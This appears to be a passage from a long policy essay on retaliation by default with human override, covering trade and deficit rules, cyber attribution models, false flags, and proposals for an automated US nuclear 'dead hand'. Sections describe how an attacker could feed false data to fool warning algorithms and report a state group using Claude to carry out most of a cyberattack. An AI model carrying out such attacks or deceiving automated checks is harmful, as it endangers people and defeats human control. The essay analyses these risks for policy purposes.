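Appeals go to the WTO's Appellate Body, which needs three judges to hear a case. Members appoint the judges by ordinary consensus, so any one country can block an appointment. The United States began blocking appointments in the 2010s, complaining that the judges had exceeded their authority and invented obligations members had never accepted. In December 2019 the number of judges fell below three, and the last one left a year later.

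A government that loses a WTO dispute can now put the case on hold indefinitely by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after the EU won a case against its ban on nickel ore exports. The United States did the same the next month after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs. Neither case reached the stage at which retaliation becomes the default, so the two governments didn't have to persuade other members to cancel it.

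In 2020 the EU and some other WTO members set up a substitute appeals procedure, but it binds only those that join. The EU also changed its law in 2021 so that it could retaliate against a country that blocks a case by filing an appeal that nobody can hear. It would do so without the WTO's authorisation, which brings back the problem the dispute rules were meant to solve.

### Fines for euro countries

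EU rules limit a government's annual deficit to 3% of GDP. In November 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted to put more pressure on France and Germany, which had both exceeded the limit. Too few finance ministers voted in favour, so the procedure stalled.

After the debt crisis that began in 2009, the EU changed how ministers vote on fines for euro countries. Under Regulation 1173/2011, ministers first have to find that a country has failed to take effective action against its deficit. The Commission then recommends a fine, which the regulation originally set at 0.2% of GDP. Under a procedure called *reverse majority voting*, the fine takes effect unless ministers reject it by a qualified majority within ten days.

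A qualified majority means at least 55% of the voting governments, representing at least 65% of their combined population. The accused government has no vote. If governments representing half the population oppose a fine, they would block it under an ordinary qualified-majority rule. Under the reverse rule, they fall short of the 65% needed to reject it, so the country has to pay.

Spain and Portugal were the first real test. In 2015 Spain's deficit was about 5% of GDP and Portugal's was over 4%. In May 2016 the Commission postponed its decision until July, after a Spanish election. On 12 July ministers found that neither country had taken effective action. A full fine would have cost Spain about €2 billion.

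The regulation allows the Commission to recommend a smaller fine or none, either because of exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the accused country. Both countries sent requests, citing their reforms and weak economies. On 27 July the Commission recommended cancelling the fines, and ministers confirmed this on 8 August.

Reverse voting did not prevent that outcome and may have made it harder to overturn. Under the rule, whatever the Commission recommends stands, even a fine of zero, unless a qualified majority votes against it. A government that wanted to punish Spain would have needed that majority. By 2024, the EU had still never fined a country for an excessive deficit. That year it rewrote the rules and reduced the fines to at most 0.05% of GDP for each six months of inaction.

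### Power moves to whoever finds the violation

When governments can't easily vote a punishment down, more depends on the people who decide whether a violation has happened.

| System | Who finds the violation | What it takes to stop the punishment | How governments avoided or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran snapback | Any state that is party to the deal | Nine Council votes, with no permanent member against | China and Russia reject the sanctions and blocked the monitors |
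| WTO retaliation | Trade experts, followed by appeal judges | Agreement of every member present, including the complainant | Losing countries appeal to a body with no judges |
| EU deficit fines | Finance ministers, on the Commission's recommendation | A qualified majority within ten days | The Commission recommended no fine |

Iran is the clearest case. France told the Council in 2025 that Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019. The breaches were public throughout, but the sanctions stayed off until three governments chose to complain. They also decided what Iran could offer to make them stop pursuing the complaint. Most of the discretion the Council gave up in 2015 passed to those three governments.

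The EU case supports the pattern less clearly. Ministers found a violation, and the Commission was lenient later, when it recommended the penalty. The voting rule also probably did not change the result. Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, usually a hard-liner on deficits, reportedly lobbied commissioners against the fines, so ministers might well have rejected them anyway. But the Commission had already used its control over timing to keep the decision out of an election campaign. That spring its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, gave "because it is France" as the reason for its patience with French deficits.

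WTO panels have less freedom. They have to rule on each complaint, and can't wait for a convenient moment or quietly drop a case against a powerful country. The United States responded by disabling the court that reviews their rulings. China and Russia did something similar when they kept the Iran panel empty. In both cases, governments that could not vote down the punishment blocked appointments that still needed everyone's consent. A president's rivals could do the same to default retaliation by refusing to fill the posts of the officials who confirm an attack.

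Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, and all of them involve governments protecting their interests, whereas the officials in the bunkers would mainly be trying to avoid a catastrophe. The officials would still have good reason to be stricter when cancellation is difficult. Suppose that wrongful retaliation is 100 times as bad as failed retaliation and that, as in the earlier example, three people are each reachable 90% of the time. If any one of them can cancel, it makes sense for the officials to confirm an attack once they are about 74% sure it is real. That threshold rises to about 95% if two must cancel, and to about 98% if all three must.

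An attacker can work this out too. Making the override harder to use makes cancellation less likely, but it also gives the attacker more reason to hope that the officials will never start the countdown, especially if the attack leaves doubt about what happened or who was responsible.

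## Default retaliation in cyber conflict

Cyberattacks often leave the victim unsure whether an attack took place or who carried it out. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts how the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or domestic sabotage. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics during the opening ceremony, using North Korean internet addresses to shift the blame to North Korea.

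Such attacks are also frequent. In November 2026 Japan announced an emergency package after intruders broke into systems at dozens of companies and government agencies, according to SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026). A default that covered every intrusion would trigger retaliation constantly, so a government would have to limit it to attacks above some level of harm. Attackers could then aim just below that level.

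Responses to a cyberattack can range from blocking traffic to destroying equipment, and can extend to military force. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that allegedly housed Hamas hackers, and a 2018 US policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack.

A government that suffers a cyberattack has usually lost data or electricity, but its leaders are still alive and able to talk to each other. They can investigate for weeks before deciding whether to retaliate. Feaver and Geers note that Iran may have waited two years to answer Stuxnet. Because leaders can still deliberate after an attack, most of the reason for counting their silence as a vote to retaliate is gone.

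### Blocking an attack and striking back

Automatic defence on one's own network is routine. Firewalls and antivirus programs block suspicious traffic without human approval, and a mistake usually does little harm. Defenders don't need to know who is attacking. In 2008 the Pentagon found malicious code on the networks of US Central Command. It never established for certain who was behind the code, but it could still respond by banning USB drives, which had carried the code in.

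Acting on someone else's network is different because the computer sending the attack often belongs to an innocent third party. Hackers hijack thousands of such machines and direct them as a *botnet*. When American officials dismantled the Coreflood botnet in 2011, they had to notify the owners of infected computers and get their permission before removing the malware. Feaver and Geers think a commander might sometimes have to disable an attacking computer without knowing who controls it, but warn that the computer could also be running a public health service.

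The best-known claim that a state planned to automate cyber retaliation concerns MonsterMind, an American programme. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, described it to the journalist James Bamford in an interview published in *Wired* in August 2014. Snowden said the software would look for the traffic patterns of foreign cyberattacks, block the attacks, and strike back with no human involvement. He objected that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might then hit a Russian hospital.

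As Snowden described it, MonsterMind would have been fully automated. The evidence for the programme is very thin. It rests on his account, and no published document is known to confirm the automatic counterattack. The National Security Agency declined to comment, and it is not publicly known whether the programme was finished or used.

### How doubt about the culprit weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model of a defender facing several possible attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and that attacker decides whether to use it. The defender then receives a *signal*, which represents all its evidence, such as the servers involved and the style of the code. The signal may also suggest that no attack happened. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

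An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains y from punishing the guilty party, but punishing an innocent one brings y − 1, which is a loss. If β is the chance that a suspect is guilty, retaliating is worthwhile when

β > 1 − y.

A defender whose y is 1/4 must therefore be more than 75% sure. The attacker attacks if x is larger than the amount by which attacking raises its risk of retaliation. This is the earlier p − r condition with the damage from retaliation set to 1.

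The defender can detect an attack that never happened, miss one that did, or blame the wrong party. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, it found intruders in its military networks. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before discovering that the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

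Suspects share the blame for an attack, so each attacker's behaviour affects the others. If two rivals attack equally often and leave identical traces, each is 50% likely to be behind any given attack. If the first doubles its attacks, the chance that the second is responsible falls to a third. The defender becomes less willing to punish the second rival, which can then attack more often too. Baliga and colleagues prove that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less and some may attack more.

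A threat aimed at one enemy can fail because of what other countries do. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* warns that concentrating on China and Russia, and hitting back hard after every attack, would tempt other adversaries to become more aggressive.

Doubt about who carried out an attack can also stop a powerful state from retaliating. In the early 2000s, hackers stole U.S. Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software in a series of intrusions known as Titan Rain. Investigators traced the attacks to addresses in China, but the United States did not retaliate. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes this to the difficulty of identifying the attacker.

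### When better detection makes deterrence worse

Baliga and colleagues show that a defender who catches more attacks does not always deter more of them. Their example uses invented figures, with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as possible attackers. In it, Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked.

At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks and correctly recognises the rest as probably Israeli. Then it improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the kind it used to miss now look Saudi.

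| | Before the improvement | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an apparently Israeli attack is Israeli | 76% | 67% |
| Chance that an apparently Saudi attack is Saudi | 100% | 50% |
| Iran's response to a detected attack | Retaliates | Never retaliates |
| How often Israel attacks when it can | 80% | 100% |
| How often Saudi Arabia attacks when it can | 50% | 100% |

An attack that looks Saudi might now be Israeli, so Iran first stops punishing Saudi Arabia, which then begins to attack at every opportunity. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, this increase means Iran can no longer be 75% sure that an attack that looks Israeli came from Israel either, so it stops retaliating altogether.

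Looking for certainty can also encourage attacks. In another example, the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in just a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the code is missing, American officials are more likely to suspect a false alarm and less willing to retaliate, so North Korea attacks a third of the time, up from a quarter before the discovery.

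In this model, reducing false alarms always helps, and so does improving detection without making identification worse. The harmful cases depend on attackers knowing roughly how good the defender's evidence is. A government that retaliates by default therefore shouldn't judge its verification by how many attacks it detects. Officials who detect every attack but often can't identify the attacker may start fewer countdowns than officials who miss some attacks but can identify who carried out the rest.

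### What to promise in advance

In the model, a defender who can commit in advance to a rule for retaliating does better, and no attacker attacks more often than it would without that commitment. But the best rule isn't to retaliate more after every kind of evidence.

Baliga and colleagues give an example with one potential attacker and two possible signals of an attack, one weak and one strong. If the defender doesn't commit to a retaliation policy in advance, the attacker takes every opportunity to attack, and the defender retaliates half the time after either signal. With the best commitment, the defender retaliates three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one. The attacker then attacks only when it has a lot to gain, so attacks are rarer. The chance that a weak signal means an attack falls from 50% to 25%, so retaliating after one would usually punish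 an innocent party.

A cyber default should therefore cover only attacks whose origin is especially clear, and leave the rest to ordinary decisions. It should also focus on adversaries whose behaviour the threat can change, who may not be the most aggressive. Some politicians and strategists have called for much broader threats. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, for example, proposed holding governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory. A default on those terms could have punished the United Arab Emirates for what the three teenagers did.

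In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence, but giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence, because a defender who is unsure will be tempted to use the milder option. Fixing the punishment in advance would remove that temptation. However, the model treats attackers and defenders as separate groups, so a country that suffers wrongful retaliation never strikes back. If it could strike back, a milder response would look much more attractive.

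The model also assumes that the defender wants to punish an attacker it has identified, so it leaves out the commitment problem that default retaliation is mainly supposed to solve.

### A false flag in numbers

A *false flag* is an attack disguised as someone else's. Suppose the country in the opening example suffers 100 serious cyberattacks over several years, 90 by its neighbour and 10 by a third country. Recognisable pieces of the neighbour's code appear in 90% of the neighbour's attacks and, by coincidence, in 5% of the third country's. The government announces that it will retaliate by default against the neighbour whenever officials find that code.

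The third country then learns to plant the code in 80% of its attacks. When it sees that the neighbour gets the blame, it attacks more often, until it is responsible for 30 of every 100 attacks.

| Situation | Neighbour's attacks with the code | Third country's attacks with the code | Chance that the neighbour is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody forges the code | 81 | 0.5 | 99% |
| The third country forges it | 81 | 8 | 91% |
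| The third country also attacks more | 63 | 24 | 72% |

The trigger is the same in all three rows, but in the last one, 28% of the countdowns would be against an innocent neighbour. An official deciding each case individually might notice that the pattern had changed, whereas a fixed rule keeps starting countdowns after the code has stopped being good evidence.

An override helps if the people entitled to cancel can recognise the forgery. In the earlier case, two of three people must cancel, each is reachable 90% of the time, and each recognises a mistake 80% of the time, so about 7% of the retaliation that goes ahead would be wrongful. But the third country made the forgery to fool these people. If each of them recognises it only 20% of the time, about 26% would be wrongful, which is hardly better than with no override.

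Baliga and colleagues find that the most attractive countries for an attacker to imitate are aggressive ones whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. A government would most naturally set a default of retaliation against those same countries. The government could reduce the danger of blaming the wrong country by requiring evidence that is hard to plant, such as an intercepted order or a human source, but this would make retaliation rarer and slower.

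### Who may approve a cyber operation

Feaver and Geers compare pre-delegation for nuclear and cyber forces. In both cases, the case for giving commanders authority in advance is that an attack may be fast and unexpected, and that responding to it takes specialised knowledge political leaders lack. But cyberattacks are harder to attribute than missile attacks, and their effects are often temporary, whereas a country that fails to answer a nuclear attack could lose everything. Feaver and Geers therefore expect pre-delegation mainly for defence, and would require positive attribution before any significant retaliation.

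Cyber retaliation is also harder to prepare. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, pointed out that a president can order the bombing of a factory at any time, but a sophisticated cyberattack may need months or years of work to get inside the target's systems. A state that promised cyber retaliation by default would need to break in beforehand and stay undetected. It couldn't prove the threat was real without helping the other side find and fix the weakness. A routine software update could also disable the planned attack without the retaliating state noticing.

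In the United States, a directive that President Obama signed in 2012 required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths or serious damage to property. In 2018 the Trump administration replaced it with a classified directive. According to Baliga and colleagues, the changes left many decisions about cyber retaliation to the head of US Cyber Command, with minimal consultation of other agencies. Congress also passed a law that year permitting the military to disrupt "active, systematic, and ongoing" campaigns of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The military can act under this law only after a finding that such a campaign is under way. Default retaliation also depends on a finding of this kind, but under the law someone must still order the operation.

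Japan's active cyber defence law, which parliament passed in May 2025, lets specially designated police officers enter a computer involved in an attack and disable the threat. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025), the police need prior approval from an independent commission and must consult the foreign minister if the computer is abroad. For a sophisticated foreign attack on government systems or critical infrastructure, the prime minister can also send in the armed forces if both that commission and the one that oversees the police approve.

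Japan's active cyberdefense operations began on 1 October 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026). They are meant to stop attacks, for example by deleting harmful programs, not to punish anyone. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) reports that new powers to collect and act on communications data won't take effect until November 2027.

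Japan's arrangement is an authorisation rule, but in an emergency officials may act first and notify the commission afterwards. The commission can then criticise the operation but can't prevent it. If officials treat most attacks as emergencies, they will in practice be acting under pre-delegation.

### Attacks run by AI

AI has shortened the time available for defence. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decisions in each campaign. Feaver and Geers argued in 2017 that cyberattacks usually move at human speed, which gives defenders several chances to spot them. An attack that waits for a person only a few times gives them fewer chances.

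This makes a stronger case for automatic blocking than for automatic retaliation, because blocking an attack in seconds can prevent damage that retaliating just as quickly can't undo. Retaliation also has to wait for attribution. Recorded Future, a security company, expects the main practical limit on Japan's new system to be how quickly officials can connect evidence from different victims. AI may speed up that work, but it can also help an attacker imitate another country's code.

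### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argued that states could deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. A state might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the project's data centres. Making sabotage the default would probably add little to this threat. A state that expects a rival to dominate it already has a strong reason to act, so its threat is easier to believe than a threat of pointless revenge, unless the rival could answer sabotage with nuclear weapons. The harder problem is finding out what the rival is doing. Without inspections, each state would have to rely mostly on its own spies, and a dangerous project could look much like a commercial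 one. A default would turn a mistaken intelligence report into an attack unless someone cancelled it. An announced deadline could give the rival time to pause the project and admit inspectors, but also time to copy the AI to a hidden site.

### Wargames with cyberattacks on nuclear command

Cyberattacks can also make nuclear default retaliation more tempting by threatening the link between leaders and their weapons. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied this danger in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, using wargames with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

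The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber *exploit*, a way of breaking into the neighbour's nuclear command system that would probably stop the neighbour from launching. They also chose at random which teams learned that the neighbour had the same ability against them.

| What the team had | Teams using nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|
| An exploit, with its own command system secure | 21% |
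| An exploit, with its own command system vulnerable | 11% |
| No exploit, with its own command system vulnerable | None |
| Neither an exploit nor a vulnerability | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, most teams that had an exploit used it, often as part of a wider campaign to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces. About 30% of the teams without an exploit still included such an attack in their plans. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in an exploit was more dangerous than fear of being hacked.

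The percentages come from small groups of teams. If the researchers divided the teams evenly, each group had fewer than 30, so 21% and 11% represent about six and three teams, respectively. The exploit was also deliberately more powerful than a real one is likely to be, and no opposing team responded to the players' moves.

Many players on the vulnerable teams said that doubts about their own command system made them more cautious about using nuclear weapons. But many of these teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by delegating the decision to launch or automating it. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and intended to tell the neighbour. A third wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines,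 could launch if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

The second of these plans would allow a nuclear reply to hacking alone. Default retaliation with a multi-party override would avoid that if officials had to confirm nuclear explosions before starting the countdown. But an intruder in the command system could still jam the override.

Schneider (2026) argues that a network's structure affects this danger. A command system that relies on a few central hubs is efficient, but it gives an enemy more reason to attack it. Complicated connections between systems make accidents more likely. Schneider and colleagues recommend fewer central hubs and more alternative routes for messages. A state that retaliated by default would need those routes for cancellations even more than for launch orders.

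## Default retaliation with an override compared with full automation

Several teams in those wargames wanted to automate retaliation so that hackers could not prevent it. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, American specialists in nuclear deterrence, have argued for something similar since 2019, mainly because they think missiles are becoming too fast for a president to respond in time. Their plan would not use people to confirm the attack or to cancel the response, whereas default retaliation with an override depends on both groups.

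### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States, and missiles cut that to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that newer weapons are shortening that time further. They quote an engineer at RAND who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles can fly low and take roundabout routes, so radars may not detect them. An enemy could use either kind to destroy parts of the command system first, leaving the surviving leaders with broken communications and contradictory reports. If the enemy thinks the United States can no longer detect an attack, choose a reply and send the order in time, it has less reason to fear retaliation.

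In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) suggest that the president, soon after the election, go through a range of possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning processing and remind the president which response best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would order the closest response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary that any strike would bring a reply.

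Their best argument is that a president might well choose more wisely in advance, with time to ask questions. Presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president who has never practised would have less than ten minutes to choose, possibly while running for a bunker. A decision made in advance would also remain in force if the president died.

*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described the original proposal as giving artificial intelligence "control over the launch button". Lowther and McGiffin reject this. They oppose using a general AI that makes its own judgements, and want narrow programs for tasks such as recognising a missile's heat signature. For each task, several algorithms of different design would have to agree before the system passed the result on. If they disagreed, a person would have to step in. An enemy could exploit this safeguard by making the algorithms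 disagree and killing the people who were supposed to step in.

### How much speed is worth

O'Brien (2019) argues in *Whither Skynet?* that the danger is much older and smaller than Lowther and McGiffin suggest. Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over long distances, so it gives leaders more warning, although its landing point is harder to predict. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast have threatened Washington for decades. The United States also always has ballistic missile submarines at sea.

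Many land-based missiles might survive too. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations in which hundreds of American silo missiles survive a Russian first strike. According to another analysis it quotes, the United States would then have more warheads for each remaining target than before the attack, because many of Russia's silos would be empty.

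These replies address the fear of losing the weapons better than the fear of losing the people who can order their use. A submarine that survives is no threat if its crew never gets a valid order. O'Brien suggests cheaper ways to deal with this problem, including mobile command posts, letters of last resort like Britain's, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight.

Automation also saves less time than it seems to. In the earlier timings, sensors needed 3 minutes to detect an attack, officials conferred for 8, and launching took 5. A machine that decided instantly would still need 8 minutes, so it couldn't launch before a missile with a six-minute flight landed unless automation also made launching faster. The override design needs 16 minutes before anybody has time to cancel. On these figures, automation helps a state launch before impact only when the flight lasts between 8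 and 16 minutes. A state that is willing to retaliate after impact doesn't need the extra speed.

### Fooling the machine

Falcone and colleagues describe two ways to feed false data into a warning system. An attacker can hide real missiles, which would suit another major nuclear power planning a first strike, or invent missiles, which would suit a terrorist group or a minor power hoping to start a war between others. Hiding missiles could defeat any of the arrangements, at least until the missiles exploded. Invented missiles are most dangerous when the system can retaliate without anyone believing they are real.

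O'Brien expects an adversary to flood American sensors with misleading data before a crisis and to damage the sensors and communication links once fighting starts. Lowther and McGiffin cited a program that had mastered the board game Go as an example of machine learning, but O'Brien replies that a Go player can be sure the stones on the board are real.

The program could also learn by playing the game repeatedly, and Lowther and McGiffin admit that nuclear war offers no such practice. They think existing sensors collect plenty of data for narrow tasks. That is plausible for recognising a rocket's exhaust, since countries often test missiles and launch satellites, but much less plausible for recognising the start of a nuclear war. Falcone and colleagues warn that designers would have to make up for the missing data with simulations based on intelligence, which may be wrong. A program trained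 mostly on data from Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one.

Experience with the system won't reveal such faults quickly, because almost every day passes without an attack. Even a program that always answered "no attack" would have a perfect record so far. Falcone and colleagues worry that operators will come to trust a program that is right every day for years.

Requiring several algorithms to agree helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three algorithms each wrongly accept 10% of false alarms. If their errors are independent, all three will accept only one false alarm in 1,000. But if 10% of false alarms come from false data that misleads all three, all three will accept about 10% of false alarms, which is no better than using one algorithm. The simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979 was false data of this kind, though algorithms reading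 the sensors directly would have detected no attack.

Two automated systems could also set each other off. If one launched by mistake, the other would detect a real attack and retaliate before either government understood what had happened. An override window at least gives leaders time to call each other.

### What the override keeps and gives up

| | Authorisation rule | Default retaliation with a multi-party override | Full automation |
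|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of retaliation after a real attack | Lowest, since leaders may be dead, cut off or unwilling | High once officials have confirmed the attack | Highest, if the sensors, software and links to the weapons all work |
| Speed | Leaders need time to confer and decide | Officials need time to confirm, and others need time to cancel | The decision takes almost no time |
| Resistance to decapitation | Weak | Strong if the leaders die, weak if the officials who confirm attacks die | Strong if people die, weak if sensors or computers fail |
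| Resistance to deception | An enemy has to fool enough people to get an order | An enemy has to fool the officials, then fool or cut off enough of the people who can cancel | An enemy only has to fool the equipment |
| Responsibility for a wrongful launch | Those who gave the order | The president who armed the default, the officials who confirmed the attack and those who failed to cancel | The president who switched the system on and the people who designed it |

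Automation improves the certainty of retaliation less than the first row might suggest. In the voting example, when each leader had a 30% chance of being reachable, retaliation failed after 82% of real attacks under the authorisation rule and 0.3% under the two-of-three override, which leaves automation almost no room to improve on the override. Automation can remove the risk that the officials responsible for confirming an attack are dead or refuse to start the countdown. That risk may be a serious gap in the override design, but a state could also reduce it by placing more officials in more bunkers.

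O'Brien quotes an old IBM training document's argument that a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable". Lowther and McGiffin would say that the president made the decision when choosing the responses. But the president would have chosen them for imagined attacks, and the machine would match the real attack to the imagined one it most resembled. The override design at least requires somebody to look at the actual evidence. However, it spreads the blame so widely that each person involved might expect another to prevent a mistake.

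### The yearly risk of a wrongful launch

For the table, suppose that a serious false alarm comes once in 20 years (a 5% chance each year), that each of the three officials from the voting example can be reached 90% of the time, and that the machine accepts every alarm.

| Arrangement | False alarms that lead to retaliation | Wrongful retaliation in a year | Wrongful retaliation in 20 years | The same, if two rival states both use the arrangement |
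|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three must authorise | 8.6% | 0.4% | 8% | 16% |
| Two of three must cancel | 19.1% | 1% | 17% | 32% |
| Machine that accepts every alarm | 100% | 5% | 64% | 87% |

If a war started by mistake is just as bad as one started by a deliberate attack, changing the arrangement is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of attack by more than it raises the yearly chance of wrongful retaliation. Moving from the authorisation rule to the override raises the chance of wrongful retaliation by about half a percentage point, and moving from there to full automation raises it by another four.

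If a state faces an attack once in 1,000 years, as in the earlier illustration, the yearly chance is 0.1%. Deterring every attack would lower that chance by only 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to make either change worthwhile. The override could be worthwhile only for a state that would otherwise expect an attack more often than about once in 190 years. The machine could be worthwhile only if the state still expected an attack more often than about once in 25 years with the override in place.

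Lowther and McGiffin reply that the system would run on automatic only during a crisis, which is a good point. Suppose it does so for two weeks, with a 1% chance of attack each week. At the usual rate of false alarms, full automation adds only about 0.16 percentage points more risk over those two weeks than the override does. Full automation would be the better choice if it cut the chance of attack from 2% to 1.8%.

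But false alarms probably become more common in a crisis. Both sides put forces on alert, hackers probe the warning networks, and a third party that wants a war has its best opportunity to provoke one. If false alarms became 13 times as common for those two weeks, full automation would be worse than the override even if it deterred the attack completely. Nobody knows how much more common they would become, and the case for automation in a crisis depends heavily on that.

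The comparison is also unfair to both designs because it omits a safeguard from each. A real machine would reject some alarms, and it would have to reject about 81% of them to do as well as the override in the table. The three algorithms with shared false data would reject 90%, which brings the yearly risk down to 0.5%. With the override, officials have to confirm an attack before the countdown starts. If they stopped nine false alarms in ten, the risk would fall to about 0.1% a year, provided that the same false data didn't mislead everybody.

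### Buying time instead

Since 1979 the United States has kept the option to launch while an attack is still under way. Falcone and colleagues think this option pushes a president towards launching on uncertain evidence, because even declining to use it is a decision made in a hurry. They recommend *decide under attack*, the delayed launch order that James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, had proposed. The president could cancel the strike if the warning proved false, or change the order to fit what had happened if the warning was real. The forces would still carry out the order if the president died or lost contact in the meantime.

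This is an ordinary authorisation rule until a living president gives the order. Afterwards it is default retaliation, and a launch follows unless the one person entitled to cancel it does so. The president can still stop a war alone, a power that a two-of-three override takes away.

Falcone and colleagues point out a weakness that the override design shares. An enemy could fake an attack to prompt a delayed order, then cut communications so that nobody can cancel it. They expect the delay and the alternative communication links to make this difficult, since no real explosions would have damaged those links. A president might also give a delayed order more readily than an immediate one because it feels reversible, which would make the fake attack easier to stage.

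Lowther and McGiffin see a different problem with waiting. A country that plans to absorb a first strike before replying accepts the deaths of many of its people, the possible loss of its leaders, and damage to its weapons and communications. They think relying on this strategy would require a radical change in American plans, such as putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. They concede that a force able to survive a surprise attack might deter one. Their objection matters most if launching early would save lives, but an early launch can't stop missiles already in flight. At best, it could destroy weapons that the enemy had not yet fired.

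More time would also reduce the yearly chance of wrongful retaliation. Suppose the override window stays open until well after the missiles should have landed, and each person then recognises a false alarm 99% of the time, up from 80%. With the two-of-three override, the chance would fall from 1% a year to under 0.2%. Most of the remaining risk is that people know the alarm is false but can't get through.

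### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had jointly promised in 2022 to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts Russia, India and Pakistan among the seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will stay in control. The seven do not include Israel or North Korea. Russia's position is hard to interpret because it joined neither the 2022 nor the 2024 statement and still keeps Perimeter on duty.

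In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, the U.S. Congress states as policy that the use of AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear use. The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop Section 1638, writes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision lets AI assist with early warning but leaves the final authorisation to humans.

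The Trump administration has kept the American pledge. In February 2026 the Pentagon was arguing with the AI company Anthropic over how the military could use the company's models, and one disputed conversation concerned a hypothetical missile attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) quotes a senior defence official saying that policy still required "a human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". The official added that no policy under consideration would give the decision to AI.

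Congress may go further. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft of the next defence act that would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports. The draft would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. For autonomous weapons in general, it sets a longer list of requirements, including "appropriate levels of human judgment" and ways for people to supervise and stop a system. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong rules in the final act.

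None of these texts mentions a default that people can cancel, and whether they permit one depends on which human act counts as the decision:

- **Arming the default.** If a president's advance choice is enough, the override design complies. But so does the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose, since the president chose its responses too. A pledge that allows a machine to detect an attack and launch would not restrict much.
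- **Confirming the attack.** This puts a person in the loop after the attack has begun, which full automation does not. However, the officials decide whether an attack has happened, and nobody asks them whether to use nuclear weapons.
- **Declining to cancel.** A leader who considers the evidence and lets the countdown run has arguably made a decision. A dead leader has not, and the design exists largely for that case.
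- **Carrying out the launch.** Crews who turn keys after the deadline perform a positive human action in the sense of Section 1638. If the missiles launch by themselves, nobody does.

The American rules apply only to AI, but the 2022 commitment covers human involvement in carrying out a decision, whatever the technology. The override design fits that commitment best if people confirm the attack and crews carry out the launch. Even then, if the launch came after the leaders' deaths, the Pentagon would struggle to argue that a human was in the loop on the decision to use nuclear weapons.

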